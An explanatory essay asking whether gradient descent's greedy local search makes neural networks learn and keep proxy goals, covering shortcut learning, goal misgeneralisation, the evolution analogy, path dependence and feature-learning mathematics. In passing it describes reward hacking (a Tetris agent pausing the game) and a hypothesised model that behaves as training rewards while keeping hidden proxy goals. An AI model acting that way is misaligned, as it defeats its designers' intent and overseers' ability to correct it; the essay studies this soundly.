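# Greedy local search and the proxies that gradient descent learns

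## How gradient descent searches, and what a proxy is

Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognisers, game-playing agents and chatbots. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to make the network slightly better on the examples at hand.

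AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. One claim in the field is that a search that takes small steps, each immediately useful, settles on whatever easily found feature correlates with the training score, and that the finished model then keeps this proxy instead of learning what its designers wanted. Judging this claim takes some care because several other things also shape a model and can produce the same result.

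### The gradient step

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four components. The architecture is the form of the formula. The data are the examples. The task is a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on those examples; for a classifier it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The learning rule governs how the weights change, and in its basic form it fits on one line:

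new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly, so subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The engineer picks a small number as the step size, or learning rate. As Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, practitioners usually compute the gradient on a small batch of examples, take a step and repeat with the next batch. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and almost all modern training methods are variants of it.

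The step is local because it is short and the gradient gives only the slope at the current weights. A local search moves from its current solution only to nearby ones. Some computer scientists keep the term for methods that try neighbouring candidates one at a time, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies it to both gradient descent and genetic algorithms. The main consequence, which the paper calls reachability, is that a local search can miss an excellent solution if poor ones surround it, because it needs a path along which performance improves more or less all the way.

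The step is greedy because it follows the negative gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest right now, without regard to later steps. Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of an online textbook, has an example with two weights and the loss 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², which is lowest when both weights are zero. At x₁ = −5 and x₂ = −2, the loss is 10.5. The straight line from there to the minimum runs mostly along x₁, but the negative gradient is (1, 8), almost entirely along x₂, because the loss is steeper in that direction. With a step size of 0.25, the first step takes x₂ exactly to zero but moves x₁ only from −5 to −4.75, and the loss drops to about 2.3. After that, each step removes only five per cent of the remaining distance in x₁, so x₁ takes dozens of steps to get close to zero.

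A search can be local without being greedy, for instance if it moves only to neighbours but sometimes accepts a worse one at random. Real training is a little like this. The gradient of a small batch is a noisy estimate, so some steps raise the loss on the full dataset. Even without that noise, large steps overshoot. An experiment in Dive into Deep Learning used a 25-weight network, ten random starts and two step sizes. At the larger step size, the loss rose on about half of the late steps in nearly every run, though it still drifted down over time. "Greedy" therefore describes how the rule picks a direction better than it describes the loss curve.

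### Global search

A global search compares candidates across the whole space. Exhaustive enumeration, for example, lists every setting of the weights, computes the loss of each one, and keeps the best. It doesn't need a path from one candidate to the next, so a good solution surrounded by bad ones is as easy to find as any other. But a network with only 25 weights and ten permitted values for each already has 10²⁵ candidates, which is far too many to evaluate, and nobody trains a useful network this way. Global search is useful here as a comparison, because a fault that enumeration would reproduce cannot be due to the search being local or greedy. Enumeration also needs a rule for ties. If a million settings share the lowest loss, the rule could be to take one at random, the simplest, or the first on the list.

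### Cows, pastures and three objectives

Suppose a team wants a program that recognises cows wherever they appear, whether in a field, in a barn or on a beach. This is the intended objective. The team cannot write it as a formula, so they collect labelled photographs and train a network to reduce its average error on them. That average error is the training objective. In most of the photographs the cow is standing on grass, so a network can do well on the training objective by detecting grass without recognising cows. Grass is a proxy, meaning that it predicts the correct answer in training but may not do so elsewhere.

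The term "shortcut learning" for cases like this comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The paper uses the cow as an example and also reports the reverse error, in which an image model labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

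They also trained a network on a simple task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on new pictures made the same way, which is the kind of test most benchmarks use. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training data singles out shape as the rule, though people looking at the pictures expect it to be.

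Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Changing the architecture is therefore enough to remove it, even with the same data and a similar training method. They trace a model's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training yield one solution over others that fit equally well, to four sources: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. These are nearly the same as the four components that Simon and colleagues list. Replacing gradient descent with a global search would change only the optimisation method.

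The same problem is also called spurious correlation, shortcut learning and Clever Hans. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) brings together work under these names and several others. The problem has not gone away with better models. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still describes reliance on such features as common across machine learning benchmarks.

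### Three failures that look alike

A model that does the wrong thing may have got there by quite different routes, and discussions of proxies often run them together.

Sometimes the training objective itself is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn to play Tetris but learned to pause the game, because a paused game is never lost. Such programs learn by trial and error from a reward, a score that training is designed to increase, just as it is designed to reduce a loss. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a program exploits a loophole in its reward. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "outer alignment problem" for the gap between the specified reward and what the designers wanted.

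In other cases the reward is right and the data fit more than one goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same reward in every training maze. Put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, and it may go to the door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. Later writers call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation: the agent is competent, its training reward was correct, and it pursues the wrong thing. (The authors' own term, inner alignment, is narrower, and covers networks that carry out a search of their own for an internally represented objective.)

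The search may instead stop at a poor solution. The maze agent might wander and reach a door half the time, even though better weights exist, because no series of small improvements leads to them.

The training score distinguishes the last of these, a stuck agent, from the other two, because a stuck agent scores badly and the others score well. We can tell a bad reward from an ambiguous one by how the model behaves in training. Pausing Tetris is unwanted even there, whereas walking to a red door is what the designers hoped to see. A loophole can be fixed with a new reward, and an ambiguity with new data, such as a few blue doors.

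A global search would by definition fix the stuck agent, but it would not fix a flawed reward and might well exploit the loophole more thoroughly. Its effect in the red-door case is not obvious, because both goals earn the full reward and enumeration would return a tie. The proxies at issue in the worry about greedy search are like the red-door case, in which the search has already reached the maximum reward. Much of the worry's intuitive appeal, however, comes from the picture of a climber stranded on a low hill, which fits the stuck agent instead.

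### Why large networks seldom get stuck

Gradient descent mostly avoids getting trapped in poor local minima, though researchers once expected this to be its main difficulty. The loss of a deep network is a rugged surface, and Lavie and colleagues recount that classical theory gave good reason to expect a simple local method to get stuck. Dive into Deep Learning gives the usual explanation for why it doesn't. A point is a local minimum only if the surface curves upward in every direction. If each of d directions were independently as likely to curve up as down, the probability of that would be 2⁻ᵈ, which is negligible when d is in the millions. The coin-flip assumption is crude, but measurements on real networks also show that where the slope is zero and the loss is high, some direction nearly always leads further down.

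In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed how easily networks fit their data. They replaced the labels on a set of training images with random ones, so that a dog might be labelled "airplane" and there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, standard networks still reached zero training error with the same settings and only modestly longer training. On the much larger ImageNet, one network fitted 95.2 per cent of 1.2 million random labels. The networks trained on random labels did no better than chance on new images, while the same architectures trained on the true labels did well. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful.

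This changes the question from whether training finds a good fit to which good fit it finds. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the change to the number of parameters. With fewer parameters than data points, there is generically one best solution, which the search may or may not reach. When parameters outnumber data points, a continuum of solutions fits the data perfectly, and all of them have the same loss.

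When several solutions fit equally well, the search can determine which one is found. Suppose two weights must add up to 1. Infinitely many pairs fit exactly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (7, −6), and enumeration would find them all tied. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both weights at the same rate and stops at (½, ½); from (2, −3) it stops at (3, −2). Lavie and colleagues note that in linear regression generally, SGD started at the origin converges to the fitting solution with the smallest weights. They describe a similar leaning towards "simpler" solutions in deep networks as a hypothesis. Step size can also change which solution is found. Dive into Deep Learning runs gradient descent from one starting point on a curve with two hollows, and a step size of 0.5 leads to the deep one while a step size of 2 leads to a shallower, flatter one.

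Language models fit this picture only in part. Text is not fully predictable from what came before, so their loss has a floor above zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) puts that floor at roughly 0.32 nats per byte for recent web pages (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The paper's three models with 9.7 billion parameters, which differed only in their random seed, averaged about 0.45, so there was still something left to learn. The question of which solution training finds also applies here, because the three models' predictions disagreed measurably.

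### The claim in three parts

With these terms the claim about greedy search comes apart into three statements, which can be true or false separately.

1. Training finds proxies first, before it finds the intended objective.
2. The proxies persist, so that further training does not replace them.
3. Greedy local search is the cause, and a global search over the same architecture, data and loss would avoid them.

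A cow classifier might learn to rely on grass early in training, then stop once a few beach photographs had affected the loss. That would support the first statement and refute the second. Or it might rely on grass throughout training because every photograph in the collection shows a pasture. Enumeration would then also find grass detectors among the best-scoring classifiers, and the problem would be in the photographs. Evidence for the third statement has to come from changing only the search. The stars and moons example provides none, because the change that Geirhos and colleagues say blocks that shortcut is to the architecture.

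## The argument that greedy training leaves proxy goals in place

Alignment researchers developed the case for these three statements between 2019 and 2022, mostly by informal reasoning. They mainly had planning networks in mind. Hubinger and colleagues call a network a mesa-optimiser if it runs a search of its own, for example by predicting how several plans would turn out and picking the best. Such a network needs an internal objective for ranking the plans, and nobody writes that objective down. Gradient descent changes the weights according to what the network does, so it will leave in place any internal objective that produces high-scoring behaviour on the training examples.

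### Why proxies might come first

The paper's main example is a cleaning robot whose internal objective is a proxy for cleanliness. Suppose the objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. The robot scores well in training because sweeping cleans floors, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep it up again. If the objective is instead the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, the robot cleans floors in training because that is where dust is easiest to reach, but in a house with potted plants it may vacuum up the soil.

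Most of the paper's reasons for expecting proxies would also apply to a global search. Suppose that the reward depends on a lamp, and that the lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, ten seconds after the press. An agent that aims at light and an agent that aims at button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but a search that scores agents by their behaviour can't use this information, so enumeration would score the two agents equally, as with the red doors.

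A proxy can also save computation. A child that dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe without having to work out, as a child that cared only about spreading its genes would, that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. If a network has limited computation for each decision, good built-in proxies may earn a higher score than reasoning from the real objective every time, in which case even a perfect global search would select them. Proxies also far outnumber goals that match the real objective exactly, so some proxy will probably be simpler than the real objective, and any search that favours simple solutions will tend towards it.

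Local search affects the order in which a network acquires its parts. Gradient descent adjusts each weight to help given the current values of the others. It does little to develop a component that helps only in combination with several others until those others exist, so components with few dependencies tend to develop early. To pursue sweeping, the robot needs some model of how its movements lead to swept floors. Pursuing cleanliness also requires a model of how sweeping affects cleanliness, which is useless without the first model. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a network would tend to become good at pursuing proxies before it came to pursue the real objective, if it ever did. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the network's computation divides neatly into such parts. Even if the argument is right, it gives no reason to expect the proxies to remain.

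### Stopping at the first solution that works

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, will kill everyone. In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that even training an AI very hard on an exact loss does not make it represent that loss internally and keep pursuing it in new situations. He says this is because the first solutions to score well "in the search ordering of a real-world bounded optimization process" don't have the right goal inside them.

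"Bounded" is a weaker condition than "greedy". Any search with a finite budget examines candidates in some order and stops when one is good enough. For example, a search could list programs from shortest to longest and keep the first one that solves the training problems. This search is neither local nor greedy, but it will return a program that detects grass if that program is shorter than the one that detects cows. Read literally, point 16 therefore applies to almost every practical search, including gradient descent.

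Point 16 refers to deep theoretical reasons for expecting the wrong goals to come first but doesn't give them. Points 21 and 22 partly explain them. A false belief leads a network to make wrong predictions, which raise the loss, so gradient descent corrects the belief. A wrong goal, such as seeking red things when every door is red, doesn't raise the loss if it leads to the intended behaviour on every training case. Yudkowsky adds that competence has a fairly simple core that training on many different tasks will find, and that good goals have no such core. However, the contrast between beliefs and goals depends on which cases the training covers. With a few blue doors in the training, the wrong goal would raise the loss just as a false belief does.

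### From early heuristics to lasting goals

A longer version of the argument, also from 2022 and here called the greed argument, attributes proxy goals to greed itself. It follows a network from the first steps of training to a finished agent with proxy goals. Some steps in the argument are much easier to test than others.

The argument starts from a distinction between features and heuristics. Features represent things in the world, from edges and colours up to cats and social groups, and heuristics determine how the network responds to them. A heuristic can respond only to something the network already represents. A network that detects bright light and little else can learn "if the light is bright, close your eyes", but it cannot learn rules about cats until it has a cat detector. High-level features build on lower-level ones and therefore develop later. The training objective usually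 depends on something high-level, such as which animal is in the picture, so for much of training the network does not represent what its score depends on. Researchers can test this claim by examining what a network represents at different stages of training.

Gradient descent attaches heuristics to whatever correlates with the target at the time. In the cow example, a rule about green pixels lowers the loss as soon as the network can detect green. A patient designer would build up the network's picture of the world first and add decision rules once the right concept was available, but gradient descent doesn't, because a feature that doesn't yet improve the output doesn't lower the loss. This step of the argument depends most directly on the search being greedy.

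The greed argument also assumes that training does not directly reward a better understanding of the world. This is roughly true of an agent that learns from scratch by reward, but not of a language model in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, where a better grasp of what the text describes directly lowers the prediction loss. Developers train the model towards the behaviour they want only afterwards, when it already has many high-level concepts. The remedy proposed with the argument also trains a purely predictive model first, then teaches it to follow instructions. But it includes a special penalty, absent from ordinary pretraining, to remove heuristics during the predictive stage.

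The argument next relies on gradient starvation, in which one feature loses training signal because another already explains the examples. If grass gives the right answer for 98 photographs out of 100, only the other two still push the network strongly towards recognising cows, and the network may fit those by learning another crude rule. The effect has a mathematical basis in simple models, but the argument assumes that it also stays strong enough, for long enough, in large ones. A proxy that makes mistakes in training always leaves some signal for improving on it, so whether it stays in place depends on how often the data contain exceptions and how long training goes on.

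The remaining steps are much more speculative. The greed argument treats general intelligence as all or nothing, so a system either has a general-purpose method for solving problems or doesn't. A network that acquires one will do so late, because the method is complicated and of little use without a rich picture of the world. By then the network has many heuristics that work fairly well. In principle, training could now aim the problem-solver at the right concept and discard the heuristics. According to the argument, it won't, because the heuristics contain the practical knowledge of how to get things done. Similarly, if today's geneticists were changed to care only about spreading their genes, they would still need a great deal of retraining to be any good at it, even though they know exactly what a gene is.

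Changing the goals of a network in the same position would improve its score little at first, so the gradient towards that change would be weak. Making its existing heuristics more effective would improve the score immediately. Training therefore adapts the problem-solver to serve the heuristics, which gradually become goals. After that, a stronger problem-solver usually improves the score more than a small correction to the goals does. Training corrects the goals only when the proxies start to lower the score. According to the argument, even these corrections stop once the model has learned enough about its training to behave as training rewards while keeping its proxy goals.

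Nobody had observed this sequence when the argument appeared, and the sharp onset of general intelligence is an assumption. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes language models as growing somewhat less shallow each year from 2023 to 2025. That looks gradual, although it compares successive models, not stages of a single training run. The argument may not need a sharp onset, as long as general problem-solving arrives after the heuristics have taken hold.

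Greedy training could also affect how single-minded the resulting agent is. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that passing up chances to pursue its goal will eventually lower an agent's score, so a greedy optimiser should produce an agent that maximises one goal at the expense of everything else. The essay also expects blind algorithms such as SGD to be very bad at instilling a particular goal, so it doesn't conclude that the agent's goal would be the one its designers intended.

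### The comparison with evolution

Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from human history. Natural selection favoured organisms according to their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes directly and through relatives. Yet the humans it produced care about food, sex, friendship and much else, and they use contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives the example of a taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat well but led people to eat badly after they invented fast food. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that this is the only known case in which an outer search produced general intelligence, and that it produced the wrong goals.

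*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) reconstructs the inference as follows: evolution is like a loss function, humans do not want to minimise that loss, so AIs will not want to minimise theirs.

Some critics dispute the premise about humans. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence enormously increased the number of humans, which counts as evolutionary success. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids*, another page of their supplement, that hardly anyone tries to maximise their offspring. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and in the most industrialised regions births per woman fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. Both sides can be right, because a proxy may serve an objective well for a very long time before it stops doing so.

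The differences between the two searches matter more. Natural selection shapes a brain only indirectly, through a genome of about three billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. Gradient descent adjusts every weight of the network directly, on every batch. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution had a far harder task, because it had to specify in genes an organism that would grow up to want something highly abstract, whatever its surroundings. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to get a well-behaved model by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which nobody is trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that genes for being a real friend are a compact way to make someone a convincing friend, and that natural selection favours compact solutions more strongly than gradient descent does. They therefore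 expect AIs to learn proxies that are less congenial to humans than humans' own proxies are to one another.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) compares AI training with dog breeding, because breeders, like AI developers, choose the conditions under which they select. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, though the essay allows that a superintelligent dog might still replace us with better owners. More importantly, it points out that no genome contains the concept of genetic fitness, and humans took thousands of years to arrive at it, whereas a current language model can define it on request and can also describe what its developers want from it. The greed argument's first step therefore fits evolution very well, since the drives came before the concept, but fits a pretrained language model badly. The essay concedes that a model can have a concept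 without being motivated by it, so the argument's later steps could still hold.

Other critics think that the learning a person does within one lifetime is a closer match to training than evolution is. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) notes that the animals of a single generation together take many billions of learning steps. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the brain's reward circuitry to the training signal, and a person's values to the model's. Brains and language models both start with largely random connections, change them by a local rule, and learn from prediction, reward and a lot of language. There have also been billions of people to learn from, but only one history of human evolution.

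But people don't simply pursue their brain's reward signal. They care about their children or about music, and many would refuse a drug that stimulated the reward circuitry directly. So on this comparison too, a learner can evidently end up with goals other than its training signal. The comparison's defenders reply that this need not be a failure. Someone who gives a dog a treat for lifting its front paws wants a dog that stands on its hind legs, and doesn't need it to value treats or lifted paws for their own sake. Similarly, designers need training to build the values they intend, whether or not the model adopts the training objective itself. This comparison is also imperfect, because it is unclear whether the brain has any single quantity that acts as a reward, and because, as the selective-breeding essay observes, people cannot redesign their own reward circuitry, while developers can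 change a model's reward as they like.

Both comparisons show that a local search can produce a capable system whose goals differ from the criterion that shaped it. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more than this for evolution, which they called an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. We can't tell from either comparison whether greed was responsible, because evolution and brains both proceed by small local changes and there is no human produced by global search to compare with. The genetic bottleneck, the missing concept and the change from the savanna to a modern environment could each account for some of the mismatch. Another commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution: a low loss doesn't reveal how a network achieves it, so it is a poor guide to behaviour in new situations. That is true, but it applies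 equally to a network found by enumeration.

### Whether early circuits survive

A proxy goal lasts only if the part of the network that computes it remains through the rest of training, or if whatever replaces that part inherits the goal. Whether this happens depends on how path-dependent training is, meaning how much the final model depends on what it learned earlier and in what order. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger describe the two extremes in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), in terms of circuits, which are groups of connected units that do a particular job.

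| | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Early circuits | They stay and go on doing the same work in the final model | Stronger circuits often destroy and replace them |
| Separate training runs | They learn different circuits and end differently | They end in much the same place |
| The model halfway through | It is a good guide to the finished model | Its high-level properties often change late |
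| Predicting the outcome | One has to follow training stage by stage | One can compare finished solutions, for instance by simplicity |

Hebbar and Hubinger group these properties because they hypothesize, but say they have not proved, that the properties tend to occur together. The greed argument requires only some of them. Early circuits must have a lasting effect, but separate runs don't have to differ. According to the argument, networks should learn much the same features in much the same order every time, because the data and the training process fix that order, and their final goals should still develop from the first heuristics. If every cow classifier first learned to detect grass and kept that circuit, the runs would agree and the early circuit would survive in each. Hebbar and Hubinger allow for this case by distinguishing consistency over time from consistency between runs. Similar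 behavior across runs with different random seeds therefore doesn't refute the greed argument, nor does divergent behavior confirm it.

They also raise a possibility that contradicts the argument's last steps. "General intelligence circuitry" might develop late in training and wipe out many earlier circuits, because it handles more cases with fewer parameters. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes how greedy search could produce this in small steps. The network learns what it is being trained to do, and a new circuit begins to use that knowledge to choose actions, which works better than the old proxies. Each update then gives the new circuit a little more influence, until the proxies no longer matter. Hubinger thinks it is more likely that the proxies become long-term goals. The search is equally greedy in both cases, so greed alone does not determine which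 outcome occurs.

Hubinger's talk gives evidence both for and against path dependence. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times on the same data, and some of the resulting models behaved very differently on new kinds of test. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, is also notorious for runs that succeed or fail by chance. These results concern differences between runs, and the greed argument doesn't depend on such differences. Grokking is more relevant. In grokking, a small network trains for a long time on an arithmetic task without finding a general solution, then learns an exact algorithm. The greedy search did replace its early solution in this case, though on a tiny problem and after unusually long training. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence overall.

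On the other side, a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cites work on "ossification", in which earlier training makes a model harder to change later. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, allows that arguments about the path training takes may be irrelevant, as they would be if training could always reach the kind of model it favours. Another commenter thinks that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others not, and that developers might be able to choose between them.

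## Why some features are learned first: the mathematics

For a few simple kinds of network, researchers can derive the order in which gradient descent learns features and how long each one takes. The derivations show that it learns some features long before others, which supports part of the claim about greedy search, but the early features need not be proxies. Fewer results address whether learning an early feature prevents the network from learning a later one, and most of those depend on the loss as much as on the search.

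### Two features in a linear network

The simplest network that learns features in a clear order has two layers and no nonlinear step between them. It multiplies its inputs by one set of weights and the results by another. A single layer could compute the same functions, so the network has little practical use. But it trains differently from a single layer because its output depends on products of weights.

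Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out this training exactly for inputs that are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally. The relationship between inputs and outputs then splits into separate features, each with a strength s that measures how closely the feature goes with the output. The signal for one feature passes through a first-layer weight b and a second-layer weight c, so the network's response to the feature is a = bc. The squared error, ½(s − bc)², is lowest when the response equals the strength. If the gradient steps are very small, the two weights change at the rates

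db/dt = c(s − bc) and dc/dt = b(s − bc)

where t is training time. Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so two tiny weights barely move at first. If they start equal they stay equal, and the response follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is much smaller than s, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and it levels off as it gets close to s. The curve is S-shaped, with a long flat stretch before a rapid rise. Starting from a₀, a reaches s/2 at t = ln((s − a₀)/a₀) / (2s).

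Suppose two features both start at a = 0.001. The one with s = 1 reaches half its final value at about t = 3.5, and the one with s = 0.25 does so at about t = 11. At about t = 5.8, the strong feature is 99 per cent learned and the weak one has reached less than 7 per cent of its final value, so for a while the network has in effect learned only the strong feature.

*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a model that has no hidden layer. In that model, the response to each feature moves towards its target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. Starting from zero, the two features in the example would both reach half strength at about t = 0.7. Gradient descent is just as greedy here, but it learns both features at the same time. The long gap therefore comes from taking greedy steps on a product of layers, and depends as much on the architecture as on the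 search.

Nam and colleagues also drop the assumption that all inputs vary equally. A feature then grows at a rate that depends on its strength multiplied by the variance of its input, so a model can learn a feature first because it is conspicuous rather than because it predicts better. For example, a model could learn to detect a large patch of grass before it learns to detect a small cow.

### Plateaus and drops

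With many features of different strengths, the loss falls in steps. Setting all the weights to zero gives a saddle, a point where the loss surface is flat but slopes down further out in some directions. It is flat because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layers as factors, which are all zero. Training from very small weights starts close to this saddle, and the loss stays on a plateau until one feature has grown large enough to reduce it noticeably. The loss then drops quickly, the network approaches another saddle, and the loss plateaus again while the next feature grows. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

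*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows why such different architectures learn in this way. It proves that, for a very broad class of networks, any resting point of a narrow network is also a resting point of a wider one, for instance when two units together compute what one unit did before. It also proves that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the wide network keeps behaving like a narrower one. Training from small weights tends to run close to such states, adding roughly one effective unit at each drop in the loss.

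A unit is a neuron in an ordinary network, a small image filter in a convolutional network, and an attention head, which combines information from different words, in the models behind chatbots. During training, a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, learns functions with more and more kinks. The tendency of training to favour simple functions is called simplicity bias, and one precise measure of a function's simplicity is how few units it needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that training starts out this way in linear networks, but their arguments for the path from one saddle to the next are partly heuristic.

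*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the account that most resembles the greed argument. It divides the neurons of a two-layer network into dormant and active ones. Each dormant neuron turns towards whatever best matches the error left by the active neurons, and it grows faster the better the match. The first dormant neuron to pass a threshold becomes active, all the active neurons readjust, and the process repeats with the smaller error. For networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, this procedure predicts the order in which periodic features appear. The paper's proof that the procedure matches gradient descent covers only a very simple linear network in which each input has its own pair of weights.

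Results for deep nonlinear networks cover mainly the first step. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves that when a deep ReLU network leaves the first saddle by the fastest route, its later layers carry little more than a single direction of information. The paper conjectures that the network then visits a sequence of saddles.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth activations. The plateau's length depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total depth. If those weights start at a scale of 0.01, its length is proportional to about 4.6 with two such layers, 100 with three and 10,000 with four. Rawal and DeWeese point out that training always ends at some finite budget, so the final model lacks any feature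 that has not emerged by then. They also find that networks with a single output are an exception to learning one feature at a time, because several features of the target leave the first plateau together, in proportions that the target and the data fix in advance.

The exact update rule also affects the timing. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simplified attention model that learns the directions in which its data vary, starting with the direction of greatest variation. With sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes a short step uphill and uses the gradient from there, the model learns these directions at more even intervals than with gradient descent, although both methods are equally local. Changing the data had a similar effect. When they repeated the examples that a small language model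 learned late, larger models' accuracy on mathematical problems rose by up to 18 per cent in relative terms, with gains under both AdamW and Muon, two widely used optimisers.

### Why coming first is not enough

Being learned first does not make a proxy permanent. In the example with two features, both are about 99 per cent learned or more by t = 20. The strong feature does not appear in the equation for the weak one, so learning the strong feature earlier does not slow the learning of the weak one.

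Gradient descent can later unlearn a proxy it learned early. Suppose that grass and cow shape often appear together in the data, but only cow shape predicts the label exactly. The solution with the lowest squared error then puts no weight on grass. Saxe and colleagues note that every local minimum of a two-layer linear network is a global minimum, so gradient descent eventually reaches that solution.

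If the hidden layer is too narrow to represent every feature, the network permanently leaves out the weakest ones. A network with room for ten features ends up with the ten strongest. Those ten give the lowest loss possible at that width, so exhaustive enumeration would drop the same features.

Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove that in one case gradient descent fails to find an exact fit that the network can represent. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has to fit three points in a V shape, for example a height of 1.1 at x = −0.9, 0.1 at x = 0 and 1.1 at x = 0.9. Two neurons are enough to fit these points exactly. But if the starting weights are small enough, a network of any width, even an infinite one, learns the best-fitting straight line instead, which here predicts about 0.77 at all three points.

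This happens because the neurons settle into their directions before they affect the output. While the weights are still tiny, every neuron that can raise the output either turns to the same direction or stays switched off for all three points. The neurons that share this direction then grow together and act as one neuron. Once they have produced the straight line, adding a little of any neuron that lowers the output would increase the error, so no new direction develops. In a simulation with similar data, the network still produced the straight line after two million steps.

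A global search would find the V. But the error here never falls to zero, so this is the kind of stuck search described earlier, not a proxy with an excellent training score.

### Gradient starvation

The features in Saxe and colleagues' network are learned independently of one another, partly because it is trained with squared error. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, under which learning one feature can weaken the training signal for another.

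With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the margin m of an example is its label multiplied by the network's output. The margin is positive if the network classifies the example correctly, and large if it does so confidently. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope, 1/(1 + eᵐ), measures how strongly the example influences training. This value is 0.5 at m = 0 and falls to 0.007 at m = 5, so an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no further influence, whichever feature the network used.

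In the greed argument, grass classifies 98 of the 100 photographs correctly. Suppose that cow shape would classify all 100. At the start every margin is zero, and the photographs together pull towards cow shape with a strength of 50. If the network learns only grass, its confidence grows until the pulls on grass from the 98 correct photographs and the two exceptions balance, at a margin of about 3.9. Each of the 98 now pulls towards cow shape with a strength of 0.02, and each exception with 0.98. The total pull has fallen to 3.9, about 8 per cent of what it was, and half of it comes from the two exceptions. If grass had been right in all 100 photographs, its margins would have kept growing and the total pull towards cow shape would have kept shrinking. It would have been 0.7 at a margin of 5.

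In this example the signal for cow shape is weak but never zero, which suggests that the network will learn it very late rather than never. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of delay, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

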